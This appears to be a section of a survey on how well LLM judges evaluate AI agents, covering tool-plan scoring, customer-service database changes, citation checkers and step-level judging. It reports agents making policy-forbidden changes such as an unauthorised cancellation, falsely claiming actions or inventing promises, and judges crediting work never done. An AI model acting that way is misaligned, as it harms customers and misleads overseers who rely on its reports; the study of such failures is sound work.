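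Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges, whatever their size, score between 77% and 82% for four of the five agents. They call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge cannot overcome by itself. In their detailed results, however, only the scores on plans by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 fall entirely within that range. Judges scored between 83% and 85% on plans by Llama 3.3 70B, and between 69% and 73% on plans by SmolLM3-3B.

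### Testing the ceiling

The differences between agents may arise because judges tend to give full marks regardless of the plan. If a judge always answers 1, its match on each measure is 1 − |p − 1| = p, so its alignment equals the agent's own mean score. In the example above, QwQ-32B gave full marks on everything, and its alignment of 83.3% was also the score that the program gave the agent.

Most of the agents' plans were largely right, so a judge that always answers "correct" would have an alignment far above 50%, the figure Verma and colleagues expect for a judge whose answers don't depend on the plan. The next table compares this always-"correct" judge with the six judges on hard requests without a reference. The last two columns use different prompts. The standard prompt told the judges to give 1 unless they found a clear fault, and the alternative made 0.5 the default.

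| Agent | Always answering "correct" | Six judges, default 1 | Six judges, default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Mean | 75.5% | 78.6% | 80.9% |

With the standard prompt, the judges beat the constant answer by an average of only 3 points, and on the plans of Llama 3.3 70B they didn't beat it at all. The smallest gaps are unreliable because the averaging method can shift them by up to 1.5 points. Overall, though, the height of the band depends mainly on how good the agents' plans were, so the same judges would have had a lower "ceiling" with worse agents.

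The fall with difficulty has largely the same cause. From easy to hard requests, the agents' mean score fell by 13.5 points, and the judges' alignment without a reference fell by 11.9. The alignment of a judge that always answered "correct" would have fallen by the full 13.5 points, even though such a judge detects no errors at any difficulty level.

Verma and colleagues list the default of 1 as one possible cause of the band. Changing it to 0.5 raised alignment by at most 1 point for the three agents they consider strongest, so they conclude that task difficulty is the main cause for capable agents. A simpler explanation for two of the three, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, is that their plans contained fewer errors, so a more critical judge could improve alignment less. This does not explain the small gain for GPT-5.4, whose plans scored lower than those of Llama 3.1 8B.

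For the two weakest agents, the new default raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points. Overall, it increased the judges' lead over the constant answer from about 3 points to more than 5. Part of the supposed limit on what the judges could detect therefore came from one instruction in the prompt.

Even with the better prompt, the six judges beat the constant answer by only 0.2 points on the hard plans of Llama 3.3 70B, where a perfect judge would have beaten it by 15.5. Either they found very few of the errors or their false alarms cancelled out the errors they found. Alignment alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so recall and the false-alarm rate would be much more informative.

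The same comparison is possible for one of the four measures, parameters. The agents averaged 90.5% on it over all difficulty levels. None of the six judges had an alignment above 90.0% on it, even when given the reference plan, so answering "correct" every time would have worked about as well.

### Forbidden changes to a database

AgentJudgeBench never runs the plans it tests, so a bad plan does no damage. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents that could change a customer's records. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, producing 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a reference. Companies usually have no such reference for real customers, so Im also had GPT-4.1-mini judge each conversation twice from the transcript alone.

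The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

The judge looks even worse in these counts than in the percentages. It passed about 96% of all conversations, and a judge that passed every one would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time. Its consistency is also unremarkable, because two sets of random verdicts with the same pass rate would match about 92% of the time.

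The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the company's policy and been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused. In one case, a customer asked to cancel an airline reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely.

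The judge passed all 11 of these conversations, and did so again when Im added the policy to its instructions. It had read shortened transcripts, which might have hidden the relevant facts, but it still passed 10 of the 11 when it read the full transcripts, and all 11 when it also had the policy.

Im compared the judge with a rule that checks whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether the log shows one. If the two don't match, the rule marks the conversation as failed. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model, but it could hardly have missed any, because these cases were defined partly by an unexpected change.

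A fairer test uses the larger group of 53 conversations in which the agent made any kind of wrong decision about changing the database. These include changes the agent should have made but didn't, and changes with the wrong content. The table also gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge.

| Method | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
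|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The rule missed more than half of the wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol caught some of these but raised more false alarms than the rule. The two were about equally good at telling wrong decisions from fully correct conversations, with a Youden's J of 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.42 for the rule. Im chose the 120 conversations partly by how the evaluators disagreed about them, so these raw rates would differ in ordinary use. After weighting to correct for this, Im found no significant difference in how well GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule agreed with the human labels.

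Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it fail most conversations, including correct ones. It caught 51 of the 53 wrong decisions but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations, and its J fell to 0.23. Looking only at the first column would give the false impression that the policy had fixed the judge.

Im also had a model check each change before it happened, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Two retail conversations that Im examined show one way such a check can fail. The checker, GPT-4.1-mini, received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, an order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's response. The checker rejected a valid change to the order five times, repeatedly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status, and the system then ended the conversation. About 59% of the retail tools' responses were longer than 800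 characters, so shortening the record can easily remove a fact that the judge needs.

### Credit for work that never happened

Judges can also give credit for work that the agent did not do. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, such as working in a command line or searching with images, for 9,218 runs in total. Depending on the task, a program, a judge or both scored the result. In a pilot, the judge sometimes gave points for empty outputs, for runs in which the agent had done nothing substantial and for runs without the required files.

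Every score that involved the judge therefore also goes through an audit. The audit first applies fixed rules to check for warning signs. If a run triggers one, a second judge from a different model family reads the task, the full trajectory, the files and the first judge's explanation. If the second judge finds that the evidence does not support the score, the score becomes zero.

The audit removed 143 positive scores. Liu and colleagues list as typical problems credit for tools that the agent never executed, for tasks that ran out of time and for missing files. The 143 cases are less than 2% of all runs. That isn't the judge's error rate, because a program scored some of the tasks without the judge, the second judge read only the runs that triggered a rule, and the audit looked only for undeserved credit. If the judge credited a convincing file with false contents, the run might not have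 triggered any rule.

The listed problems are also easy to detect without a language model. A program can check whether a file exists or a command ran, so it makes little sense to ask a model to infer this from an agent's account of its work.

### What code can check

The next table sorts common tool errors by how far ordinary code can detect them.

| Tool error | When code can detect it | What remains for a judge or a person |
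|---|---|---|
| Invented tool or missing required argument | Always, from the tool's definition | Whether the call was needed |
| Wrong value or dropped condition | When a database or form contains the right value | Conditions that appear only in the user's own words |
| Wrong tool | When only one tool can do the job | Whether another tool would work as well |
| Wrong order | When the test records which calls depend on others | Dependencies that nobody recorded |
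| Forbidden change | When the policy's conditions are precise enough to program | Exceptions and vague clauses |
| False claim of an action | When the system can match the claim to an entry in the log | Finding and interpreting the claim in the agent's reply |
| Irrelevant result or unsupported claim | Rarely | Comparing the text with the request or the source |

Code that can detect an error gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to supply the facts it needs. Im took the expected database changes from τ²-bench's reference answers, and suggests that a company could record in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change a record. It would not be enough for cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others, so the company would have to program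 the policy's conditions for cancelling.

Rules can also reject good work. In a study by Verma and colleagues, a human annotator checked the program's scores on 120 hard requests and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the parameter scores. In most of the disagreements about parameters, the agent had included an argument that the tool accepts but the reference plan does not use. In some disagreements about tool selection, the agent had chosen an equivalent tool with a slightly different name. Only one person checked each plan, so these rates are approximate. The programs that Lù and colleagues examined for grading web tasks were much stricter.

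A rule also misses any error outside its scope. The rule-based program in Mohammadi's support-desk study, for example, missed the invented promises. Even a complete check of the final database can miss a violation, such as when an agent skips a required check but still makes the right change. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

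Judges are more useful for free-form work, particularly when each question is narrow. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, needs a judge for 90 of its 100 tasks because they ask for things like a note or an edited file. It gives the judge short statements to mark true or false instead of asking for an overall score. In a sample of 278 decisions where human annotators reached a consensus, the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. It wrongly passed 12 of the 76 statements people had marked false and wrongly failed 16 of the 202 they had marked true. Its reports of safety failures were less reliable, since people confirmed only 10 of the 17.

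Narrow questions are harder to write when a requirement applies to the whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that judges had trouble deciding whether coding agents had followed their instructions, because the judges had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined effect.

Policy compliance may be the hardest case for both methods. In Im's study, the two annotators read the same policy and met to agree on the criteria, but their kappa on whether the agent had complied was only 0.31. Always answering "compliant" matched the human labels at least as often as the rule, the benchmark's scoring or GPT-4.1-mini did. Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a separate check on the agent's actions wherever possible, and marking the clauses that are open to interpretation.

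## How well judges find errors in research reports

In REFLECT, the best judge of reports scored the clean version above its flawed copy in 47.5% of pairs. One difficulty specific to reports is that they cite material outside the text, which the judge may not have.

### Planted report errors

The table gives pair accuracy from *Time to REFLECT* for eight of its 14 judges.

| Judge | Relevance (58 pairs) | Faithfulness (83 pairs) | Expression (30 pairs) | Synthesis (29 pairs) | All (200 pairs) |
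|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.7% | 51.8% | 43.3% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.3% | 65.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5% | 34.9% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 26.7% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 32.5% |
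| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 41.4% | 24.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex leads GPT-OSS-120B by only two pairs. Most surprisingly, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 79 of the 200 report pairs, more than GPT-5.4, although it failed on all the reasoning pairs and all but 2 of the 132 tool-use pairs. Its failure on trajectories therefore doesn't mean it can't notice any errors.

Ten of the 14 judges did best on synthesis, where the planted error is incoherence. In one published example, a report on vehicle routing recommends one traffic model for predictable congestion and another for congestion that the fleet itself causes. The edit swaps the two models, so each recommendation contradicts the reason given for it. A careful reader can see this without checking the sources. However, all the judges read the same 29 pairs, so their shared success may partly reflect how noticeable those edits were.

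Relevance errors leave fewer signs in the text. In a report on digital technology in Ethiopian universities, one edit changes a sentence about institutional readiness into one about the design of learning software. Another edit shortens an explanation of how an investment model works to a one-sentence summary. In both cases, the new text is fluent and roughly on topic. A pointwise judge never sees the original, so it has to infer that the report should have discussed institutional readiness or explained how the model works.

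Judges did no better overall on expression errors than on relevance or faithfulness, even though expression errors are visible in the text itself. This may be partly because judges reasonably called ties when the error was trivial, such as a wrong verb ending.

### Whether the judges saw the sources

The faithfulness category combines 26 wrong citations, 28 claims stripped of their evidence and 29 false statements. A judge needs the cited sources to detect most of the wrong citations, such as swapped citation numbers, although titles in the reference list might sometimes help.

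*Time to REFLECT* prints the instructions for judges of trajectories but not for judges of reports, so it is unclear whether the report judges were given the sources. Some of the reports come from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research tasks, and the benchmark includes a trajectory only where one was available, so for some reports there may have been no retrieved text to show the judges.

Based on the published counts, missing sources could account for a large part of the low faithfulness scores, but not all of it. If the judges had no sources and tied on all 26 citation pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex's 43 successes would all have come from the other 57 faithfulness pairs, for an accuracy of 75%. On the same assumption, accuracy would be 63% for GPT-OSS-120B and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even GPT-5.3-Codex would still have failed on 14 pairs of the other two types.

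Some of those 14 could also need a source, such as the altered compound name in the selenium report, but others should not. For example, one original report lists the specific ways in which a United Nations water target affects health, farming, energy and other goals. The flawed copy replaces the list with a remark that the research literature agrees on "this broad interconnectedness". A judge can see from the report alone that this sentence offers no evidence.

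### How citation checking works

A citation checker is a judge that receives the source text along with the claim. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, describe and test its method, which has three main steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The judge goes through each section of the report and lists its claims with the citations attached to them.
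2. **Get the evidence.** The research agent supplies an excerpt from each source it cites. If only the source's title is available, the judge can award half credit.
3. **Decide on support.** The judge decides whether the citations fully support the claim, and which of them support at least part of it.

The benchmark then calculates two scores. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of a claim's citations that support it at least partly, averaged over the claims. Both measure the report's quality, so citation recall is unrelated to the judge's own recall.

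Suppose the Port Ellery report makes three claims. The first has one citation, which fully supports it. The second has two citations, one that partly supports it and one that is irrelevant. The third has one irrelevant citation. Citation recall is 1/3, because only the first claim has full support. Citation precision is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2.

Mistakes can occur at every step. People and model judges may pick out different claims, as they did in Hwang and colleagues' first comparison, which made the results hard to interpret. The agent may also choose an excerpt that leaves out a qualification made elsewhere in the source.

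Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that giving the checker only the opening of a long passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. They instead check the passage in 600-character windows, each starting 300 characters after the last, and accept the citation if any window supports the claim. This can find support anywhere in the passage, but it could still miss support that is split between two distant parts.

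Claims that combine several sources cause a similar problem. Suppose one document gives the fall in nitrogen dioxide inside the Port Ellery zone, another gives the fall outside it, and the report cites both for the difference between the two. Neither document alone supports the claim, so a checker that tests each citation separately will reject both.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe their research agent, DualGraph, which keeps a map of the concepts it has found and the links between them. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, adding the map raised the number of effective citations per report from 66 to 80, but citation accuracy fell from 61% to 58%. They attribute the fall mainly to the benchmark checking each citation alone, and report that checking citations together supports this explanation.

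### Existence, support and truth

A citation can fail in three quite different ways, and a checker needs different material to detect each.

| Question | What the checker needs | How the Port Ellery report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A catalogue, a database or a working link | It cites a city report that nobody published |
| Does the source support the claim? | The text of the source | It cites a real city report that has no figures for nitrogen dioxide |
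| Is the claim true? | Other evidence about the world | It correctly repeats a figure that is wrong because of a faulty monitor |

*Time to REFLECT* describes a naturally occurring failure in a report on video-editing software. The report gives Adobe Premiere Pro about 35% of the market and Final Cut Pro about 25%, with five citations. A tool that only checks whether the cited pages exist would pass all five, but the sources are mostly market overviews and software reviews that do not clearly establish those shares.

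*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the further checks make. Its benchmark has 72 research tasks in Chinese law and divides support into fidelity and applicability. Fidelity is whether the report describes the law or case correctly, and applicability is whether that law or case supports the particular claim. For example, a report can describe a rule accurately but use it to justify a stronger claim than the rule allows. The benchmark multiplies each citation's scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, then averages the results over all citations to get the report's trust score.

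Li and colleagues had a language model revise reports written by a Qwen model that could search for laws and cases. When the feedback to the reviser identified only nonexistent sources, the trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The existence score reached almost 1, but the fidelity and applicability scores stayed about the same. When the feedback also identified problems of fidelity and applicability, the trust score rose to 0.89. Part of this gain could come from the reviser adapting to the evaluation method, which both supplied the feedback and scored the revised reports.

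Among the systems Li and colleagues compared, those that cited more sources generally had lower trust scores. Every extra citation is another chance to make a mistake, so DualGraph's lower citation accuracy could also partly reflect real errors.

Even a perfect check that sources support a report's claims does not show whether those claims are true. Goo and colleagues applied their citation checker to PubMedQA, a set of questions about the conclusions of medical studies, and compared its verdicts with whether each study's conclusion was yes or no. Agreement over 843 cases was almost exactly at chance level (kappa = 0.02). They expected this because they designed the checker to judge only whether a passage supports a claim. A team that wants to know whether a report is correct needs to test its facts separately.

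### Experts and a judge on the same claims

To compare people directly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in language processing and AI to check 80 claims from generated reports, using the same source excerpts the model was given. The researchers were to call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it.

The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the 80 claims, and on whether an individual citation supported its claim 75% of the time. In 85% of the roughly 25 disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. These were about 21 claims, or roughly a quarter of the total.

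Hwang and colleagues do not report how many claims the researchers rejected in total, so the judge's recall can't be calculated. Some of the disagreements may also come from ordinary differences between people. The researchers often found claims by Elicit, one of the research systems, confusing. Excluding Elicit raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. These figures are a fairer estimate for clearly written reports, but a judge in ordinary use will also be given confusing ones.

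The lopsided disagreements are a reason to treat a high citation score with caution. If the judge passes claims that are only partly supported by their sources, the report's measured citation recall will be too high.

### Strict and lenient checkers

GPT-4o was a strict citation checker in tests by Goo and colleagues, so not all checkers are lenient. They tested five checkers on 208 pairs of a scientific claim and a passage from SciFact, a dataset in which people labelled whether each passage supports its claim. The table restates their results as the share of unsupported pairs that each checker flagged and the share of supported pairs that it flagged by mistake.

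| Checker | Unsupported pairs flagged (of 71) | Supported pairs flagged (of 137) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check sources | 54% | 10% | 0.43 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research agent | 92% | 50% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 0.38 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 96% | 70% | 0.26 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small text classifier | 97% | 75% | 0.22 |

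DeBERTa-NLI caught almost every unsupported claim but rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. Its low J is mostly due to its cut-off for accepting a claim. Three of the checkers give a numerical score for how likely a passage is to support a claim, and Goo and colleagues measured how often each scored a supported claim above an unsupported one. DeBERTa-NLI did so 90% of the time, AttrScore-3B 88% and GPT-4o 87%, and these differences are small enough to be chance. With a better cut-off, DeBERTa-NLI could probably be as useful as the others.

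A checker's strictness has a large effect on published results. Goo and colleagues ran the five checkers on the same cited answers, written by four open-weight models. The measured rate of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. Two studies could therefore report 3% and 18% for equally reliable agents.

Goo and colleagues attribute much of this increase to strict checkers rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but the SciFact error rates can't show how much, because a checker's error rates may differ greatly between collections of claims. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 54% of the supported pairs in SciFact but flagged only about 7% of a sample of 300 cited sentences from the agents. Its false-alarm rate on the agents' sentences must therefore have been far lower, perhaps because agents tend to write close to the wording of their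 sources.

The checkers also flagged different sentences. On the 300-sentence sample, AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o gave the same verdict 92% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But the published rates imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 sentences, GPT-4o flagged 20, and only 5 sentences were on both lists. Goo and colleagues measure this overlap with negative-specific agreement:

negative-specific agreement = 2 × (sentences both flag) / (flags by the first + flags by the second)

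Here it is 10/33, or 0.30, and the other two pairs of these three checkers had similar values. Their agreement on which sentences were supported was between 0.90 and 0.96. So the high overall agreement came almost entirely from the many sentences that none of them flagged. If a team used one of these checkers to choose sentences for an editor to review, switching to another would change most of the list.

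### Setting the cut-off from human labels

More agreement between checkers would not show which one is right, so Goo and colleagues base the measurement on gold labels (human judgments they treat as correct). They also use these labels to choose a cut-off that catches a stated share of unsupported citations.

They collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, and sort the checker's scores for them from lowest to highest. To miss no more than a share α of unsupported citations, the cut-off is the score in position

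k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The checker flags every citation with a score at or below the cut-off. With 199 labelled citations and a target of catching 90%, k is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so the cut-off is the 180th lowest score. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, this rule will catch at least 90% of them on average. It makes no promise about false alarms, so a weak checker can meet the target only by flagging many good citations as well.

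AttrScore-3B caught far fewer unsupported claims when the passage resembled the claim. Goo and colleagues first set its cut-off using claims paired with a different passage from the same paper, which are easy to recognise as unsupported. With a cut-off meant to catch 90% of these pairs, AttrScore-3B caught only 37% of the unsupported pairs in SciFact, where the passage is on the right subject but does not support the claim. To catch 90% of the SciFact pairs, it would have to flag about 46% of the citations in the answers of the two research agents they tested, compared with 3% to 6% at the original cut-off.

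The SciFact pairs are deliberately difficult, and Goo and colleagues expect real citation errors to fall somewhere between the two sets in difficulty. They recommend labelling at least 200 citations from the system that the checker will monitor. Only unsupported citations determine the cut-off, so the labelled set needs to include enough of them. If the system makes few errors, people may have to read many more than 200 citations to find enough.

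### High agreement and low detection

Judges' low scores on REFLECT seem to conflict with other studies in which judges agree well with people. Hwang and colleagues list several benchmarks for research agents that report such agreement. The judge for DeepResearch Bench agreed with people 71% of the time on which of two reports was better, and the judge for ResearchQA did so 75% of the time. DeepResearchGym reports a kappa of 0.72.

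Much of the difference comes from which reports the judge compares. In their own test, Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports from six systems, and ScholarQA-CS2's scores agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues then recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems.

| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
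| The two best, which were close in quality | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement almost doubled from the first row to the last, although the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Two versions of one report that differ in a single passage are much closer in quality than reports by the strongest and weakest systems. A judge can therefore rank research agents well and still miss one wrong citation. When other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, agreement across the six systems stayed between about 51% and 57%, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

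How well a judge agrees with experts also depends on what the experts are asked. ScholarQA-CS2 scores each report on how much of the necessary content it covers. On questions near the experts' own field, this score agreed with their overall preference in only 25% of pairs, but with their ratings of coverage in 58%. Overall preference is a poor test of whether a judge can measure coverage, because an expert may prefer the less complete report for its clarity or citations.

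People may also agree with a judge more readily once they have seen its verdict. Hwang and colleagues took 151 cases in which an expert and the judge disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant, and showed the expert the disagreement, with the judge's reasons where available. Experts stood by their original answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, they either switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Some of the judge's reasons may have been good ones that the experts had overlooked. But a study that asks people whether a judge's verdict is acceptable will probably report far more agreement than one in which they give their own verdict first. Agreement also depends on who the raters are, since experts who had written the questions themselves were less willing to switch.

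Finally, agreement between a judge and a human checker can be high because there are few errors to find. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the average scores for existence, fidelity and applicability were between 0.86 and 0.96 for all seven systems in the main comparison. When most citations are sound, a judge that approves everything will agree with a human checker most of the time. Li and colleagues also say that their human audit tests whether verdicts follow the benchmark's rules, but that it can't establish objective legal truth.

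None of these agreement figures measures how many bad passages a judge catches, so they don't conflict with REFLECT's low scores. A direct comparison would require people to label individual errors without seeing the judge's verdict, in reports with enough errors to estimate recall.

Comparing reports by different writers also introduces a bias toward the judge's own writing, which REFLECT is unlikely to reveal. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Both versions of a REFLECT report come almost entirely from the same agent, so a judge's preference for that agent's writing should raise both scores about equally. But when a judge compares its own model's report with a person's, this preference could outweigh a real error.

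## Choosing how to ask the judge

After choosing a judge model, an evaluator still has to decide what the judge reads, what it must check and what form its verdict takes. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. On REFLECT's reasoning errors, GPT-5.4's pair accuracy was 37% when it rated whole runs and 56% when it rated single steps. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on whole runs.

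### What the judge sees and what it must check

A judge that reads every step usually also has different instructions from a judge that reads only the final reply, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. In October 2026, *trajectory-judge* varied the input and the instructions separately. Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5 14B either the customer's request and the reply, or those plus all the agent's steps. With each input, Mohammadi told the model either to judge the reply or to check each step against the support desk's procedure. All four versions judged the same 300 flawed runs and 141 clean ones, and Mohammadi published predictions before starting. The table gives paired discrimination for each kind of fault, and the false-alarm rate.

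| Judge sees | Judge must | Faults that leave the reply unchanged (200) | Early stops (50) | Invented promises (50) | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 | +0.78 | +0.14 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 | 0% |

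When the judge saw only the agent's reply, no instruction helped it find a fault that left no trace there. Once it could see the agent's steps, the instruction affected how many of the smaller procedural errors it caught. When told to judge the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that the agent made for the wrong amount or without checking eligibility, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product code and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. When told to check each step, it flagged all 200 cases.

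Showing the judge the steps also removed its false alarms, probably because it could confirm from the records, but not from the reply alone, that a refund was due.

Invented promises remained hard to detect in all four versions. Judging the reply with every step visible gave the best result, +0.26, but its lead over checking each step could be due to chance. The judge had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. Telling it to list every claim in the reply and find the record that supports each one might work better, but Mohammadi did not test this. All these results come from one small model and one simulated support desk.

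*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, from August 2026, also found that judges did better when they saw more of the run. It has 931 runs by agents operating Android phones, which people labelled as successes or failures. A simple judge built on GPT-5-mini was right on 83.8% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot and 90.8% when it saw up to 48. Judges built on three other models gained about 2 to 6 percentage points. The last screenshot can be misleading because an agent may finish the task and then go to another screen. One agent created the requested folder and then opened a different location, and judges that relied on the final screen called the run a failure.

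When the total number of pixels is fixed, a judge can do better with fewer, larger screenshots. GPT-5-mini judged 90.8% of runs correctly with 48 screenshots, but 86.7% with 192 smaller ones.

### Whole runs or single steps

*Time to REFLECT* compared judging a whole run with judging one step of a trajectory or one passage of a report. The table gives pair accuracy for the four judges it tested, each with and without a rubric.

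| Judge | Rubric | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.9% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 25.0% | 55.7% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.0% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
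| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 3.6% | 25.7% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

The narrower view did better in all 16 comparisons, by 2.8 to 34.3 points. The gains on trajectories may apply only to reasoning errors. *Time to REFLECT* calls these results "process-level", which elsewhere in the paper includes tool use, but the whole-run figures with a rubric are identical to its results for reasoning alone.

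The comparison also makes the step judge's task easier than it would be in practice. The judge receives the user's question, all the earlier steps and one candidate next step, either the altered step or the original, so it never has to find the error in a long run. Some of the gain may also come from fewer ties, since a one-step change is more likely to affect the score when the judge rates only that step. GPT-5.4's 55.7% is not far above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing if there were no ties.

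Which view works better also depends on the error. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the narrow view on repeated searches and, in reports, on missing evidence, incomplete coverage and poor expression. A step judge can notice a repeated search because its prompt includes the earlier ones. Both models did better with the whole run on shallow reflection and on reports that drift off topic. For example, the passage about learning-software design in REFLECT's report on Ethiopian universities reads well by itself but looks out of place beside a discussion of institutions.

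*Time to REFLECT* says in its introduction that fine-grained judging helps most with large structural failures that a judge must trace across several stages. But its detailed results support this only for repeated searches, not for the other errors that depend on wide context.

Judging every step can also produce many false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of clean steps, and its mistakes are independent, the share of clean n-step runs with at least one false flag is

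1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly flags 3% of clean steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 60% of 30-step runs that contain no errors. To keep that figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.17% of clean steps. A judge's mistakes within one run are probably related, which would lower the 60% somewhat. REFLECT's pair accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it compares scores only for the altered step and its original.

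Step judging also requires much more reading. With REFLECT's prompt, the judge rereads all the earlier steps for each step it judges. For 30 steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps, about 15 times as much as in a single pass. An evaluator can reduce this by judging only the steps that matter most, such as payments, or by giving the judge a summary of the earlier steps, but a summary might leave out the evidence that reveals an error.

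### Rubrics and answer formats

The same results show that a rubric helped judges on reports but mostly hurt them on reasoning. On reports, it improved all eight results by 4 to 34 points. On reasoning, it lowered six of the eight results by up to 13 points, left Qwen3-32B's whole-run accuracy at zero, and raised GPT-5.4's whole-run accuracy by 14 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that report errors correspond closely to rubric dimensions such as relevance and factual accuracy. When scoring a trajectory, a judge has to follow evidence across many steps while giving several scores, and weaker judges may not manage both.

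The rubric's content probably matters too. The rubric for single steps covers relevance, quality and contribution, but not whether the step is true, so a judge that detects an invented finding has no obvious score to lower.

Some of the gain on reports could also come from a finer scale rather than better detection. Without a rubric, REFLECT's judges gave trajectories and steps one score from 1 to 10. With a four-part rubric, the average score can take 17 values instead of 10, so ties are less likely. This may have raised accuracy on reports if the report judges used similar scales, but it cannot explain why accuracy fell on reasoning.

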